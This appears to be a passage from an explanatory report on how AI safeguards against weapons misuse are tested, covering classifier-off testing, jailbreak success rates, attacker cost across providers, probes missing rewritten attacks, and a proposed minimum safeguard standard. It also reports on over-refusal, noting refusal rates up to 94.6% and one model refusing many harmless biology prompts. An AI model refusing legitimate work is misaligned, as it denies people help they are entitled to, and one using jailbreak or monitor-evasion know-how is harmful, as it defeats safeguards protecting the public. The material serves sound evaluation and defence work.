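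SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why it is useful to test safeguards separately. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received several versions of OpenAI's new model on 26 October, including one with the biology classifiers switched off. It asked them for help with evading biosecurity screening. The complete system refused every request, but the version without classifiers rarely refused. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings four days later, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without classifiers. OpenAI released the model publicly on 17 November.

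A test of only the complete system would have given it a perfect score on these requests, but the model would have done almost nothing to stop an attacker who got past the classifiers. Only OpenAI could provide a version with the classifiers switched off, so outsiders need a developer's cooperation for this kind of test.

Outside testers can learn something about safeguards without the developer's help. *RefusalBench* compared how 19 models responded to the same biology prompts in May 2026 and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals (99.8%) carried the same safety code, which suggests that they came from the system serving the model rather than the model itself. A high refusal rate is a poor measure of safety when many of the prompts are legitimate. Three of the 19 models failed to refuse even the prompts that the researchers had included as ones every model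 should refuse.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tries to account for both kinds of mistake. The company, which compares AI models, launched its Safety Index on 1 December. The score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests on the same subjects that it answers, giving more weight to refusals. A model that refuses everything therefore can't get the top score. The index combines four public tests with the company's own test of whether refusals withstand common jailbreaks. It also distinguishes refusals by the model from blocks by the developer's system.

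Artificial Analysis tests hosted models through their developers' own interfaces, with whatever safeguards those include. It runs open-weight models itself, without any classifiers. This fairly compares what a determined attacker could use, but understates the protection on a service whose operator adds filters to an open model. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It provides little information about how models handle dual-use questions, such as those from the student with the dying virus, which account for many of the difficult decisions in practice.

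### The position in late 2026

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives more recent success rates per attempt. Its tests draw on jailbreaks that people developed in its public contests, and it keeps the test prompts private so that developers cannot train on them. The newest reports, from 17 and 18 November, include two OpenAI models and one from Google:

| Model | Attacks seeking chemical weapons help that worked | Attacks seeking biological weapons help that worked |
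|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 12 attempts on Gemini 4 Neon and 50 on GPT-6.2 Astra. On a hosted service, the developer's monitors might well notice an account making 50 attempts. A single success also gives an attacker much less than a universal jailbreak would.

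Google's safeguards therefore still seem to have been weaker than OpenAI's in November. These figures can't show whether Gemini 4 is better protected than Gemini 3.1 Pro, because FAR AI used different attacks and counted universal jailbreaks instead of single answers. The clearest evidence of change in Grok is still FAR AI's comparison of versions 4.3 and 4.5, in which protection improved in one of five domains.

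In Gray Swan's November contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to anonymous models over 12 days, and 2.8% of the messages broke the safeguards. That average hides large differences between people and between models. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, had any success, and they averaged 133 successes each. The rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A developer worried about the best attackers therefore needs different figures from one interested in typical users.

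Any of these results can become outdated even if no new model is released, because the developer of a hosted model can change its safeguards at any time. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeatedly tested models from ten developers on 542 expert-written biology prompts. Between 6 October and 5 November most scores barely changed, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. This made the model more useful to biologists, but it also meant that a test from October no longer described the model they were using.

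UK AISI's most recent test of OpenAI's models measured their abilities with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. The result shows how much depends on the safeguards, but the test did not measure how well they work.

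UK AISI also tested a safeguard for open-weight models that work with proteins instead of ordinary language. In October, it reported that filtering the models' training data was effective and removed little else, but that fine-tuning might undo the effect. O'Brien and colleagues found something similar for language models.

### The weakest provider

FAR AI mainly argues that an attacker who fails with one model will try another, so if several models can help with the same harmful task, the attacker only has to break the easiest. FAR AI estimates that this would cost $58, even if Anthropic made Claude ten times harder to break.

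This gives the public a reason to care about the least careful developer, and it limits what a careful one can achieve alone. But it applies only to tasks that the least protected model can do. Timm and colleagues compared safeguards, not how much each model could contribute to an attack, so their results don't identify those tasks. If only the best-protected model can do something dangerous, its safeguards still prevent harm. Moving between providers also gives an attacker more chances to get caught, though fewer if the providers don't share information about suspicious users.

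Open-weight models are the extreme case, because their users can leave out any classifier. When a hosted model has weak safeguards, its developer can still strengthen them for every user. That makes the results for Grok and Gemini more frustrating but also more useful, because FAR AI sent the affected companies the details before publishing.

Competition may discourage companies from strengthening their safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the safety policies of 12 companies and found that several judge their own risks partly by comparison with competitors. A company can then treat a rival's weak safeguards as a reason to relax its own, and standards could fall throughout the industry. They also scored the policies against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, but a company that matched the best of its peers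 on every criterion would have scored 54%. Companies could therefore improve their policies considerably without new ideas, and FAR AI takes the same view of technical safeguards.

### A minimum standard

FAR AI proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards for every leading model. Under version 1.0, no known or easily found combination of the techniques FAR AI tested should reliably get usable help with CBRN weapons, explosives or cyberattacks. Developers can choose how to achieve this, but FAR AI recommends combining filters on inputs and outputs, probes, monitoring of the model's written reasoning, and training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions. Anthropic and OpenAI already use several of these, so FAR AI argues that cost and technical difficulty are poor excuses for other developers.

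A model that fails the standard is vulnerable to attacks that competitors already stop, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to other kinds of attack. FAR AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services, use it to decide which models need closer testing, and refer to it in international agreements.

A developer could pass a test of known attacks by training its classifiers on the published techniques, without becoming much harder for a new attacker to break. This is a real danger, since Kramár and colleagues' probe for Gemini caught nearly all known jailbreaks but missed many attacks that another model had rewritten. UK AISI also warned in November that the choice of attacks in a test can make claims about a monitor's reliability misleading. FAR AI's ranking may have a related bias. FAR AI had reported jailbreaks to Anthropic and OpenAI in earlier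 tests, so both companies may have had more practice against attacks like the ones it used.

The objection is a good reason not to treat the standard as proof of safety, but patching known attacks still has some value. A novice is most likely to use a published jailbreak, and FAR AI says that some of the components it used take about 15 minutes to find online. There are also more than 100 million combinations, so a developer can't pass by blocking a short list of prompts. Peng and colleagues found that a filter trained on imitations of one attack stopped most new variants of it, so patching can generalise when a developer does it well. It is much less likely to help against an entirely new kind of attack.

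FAR AI plans to update the standard and include adaptive attacks in later versions. The standard will stay current only if outsiders find new jailbreaks and are free to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe several obstacles in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Companies have different reporting procedures, and some require confidentiality agreements that stop researchers from publishing what they find. Testing for harmful answers usually breaks a developer's terms of use, and the legal protections for people who report ordinary security flaws often exclude jailbreaks. Researchers who want to help may therefore lose their accounts, and the developer decides how serious their findings are.
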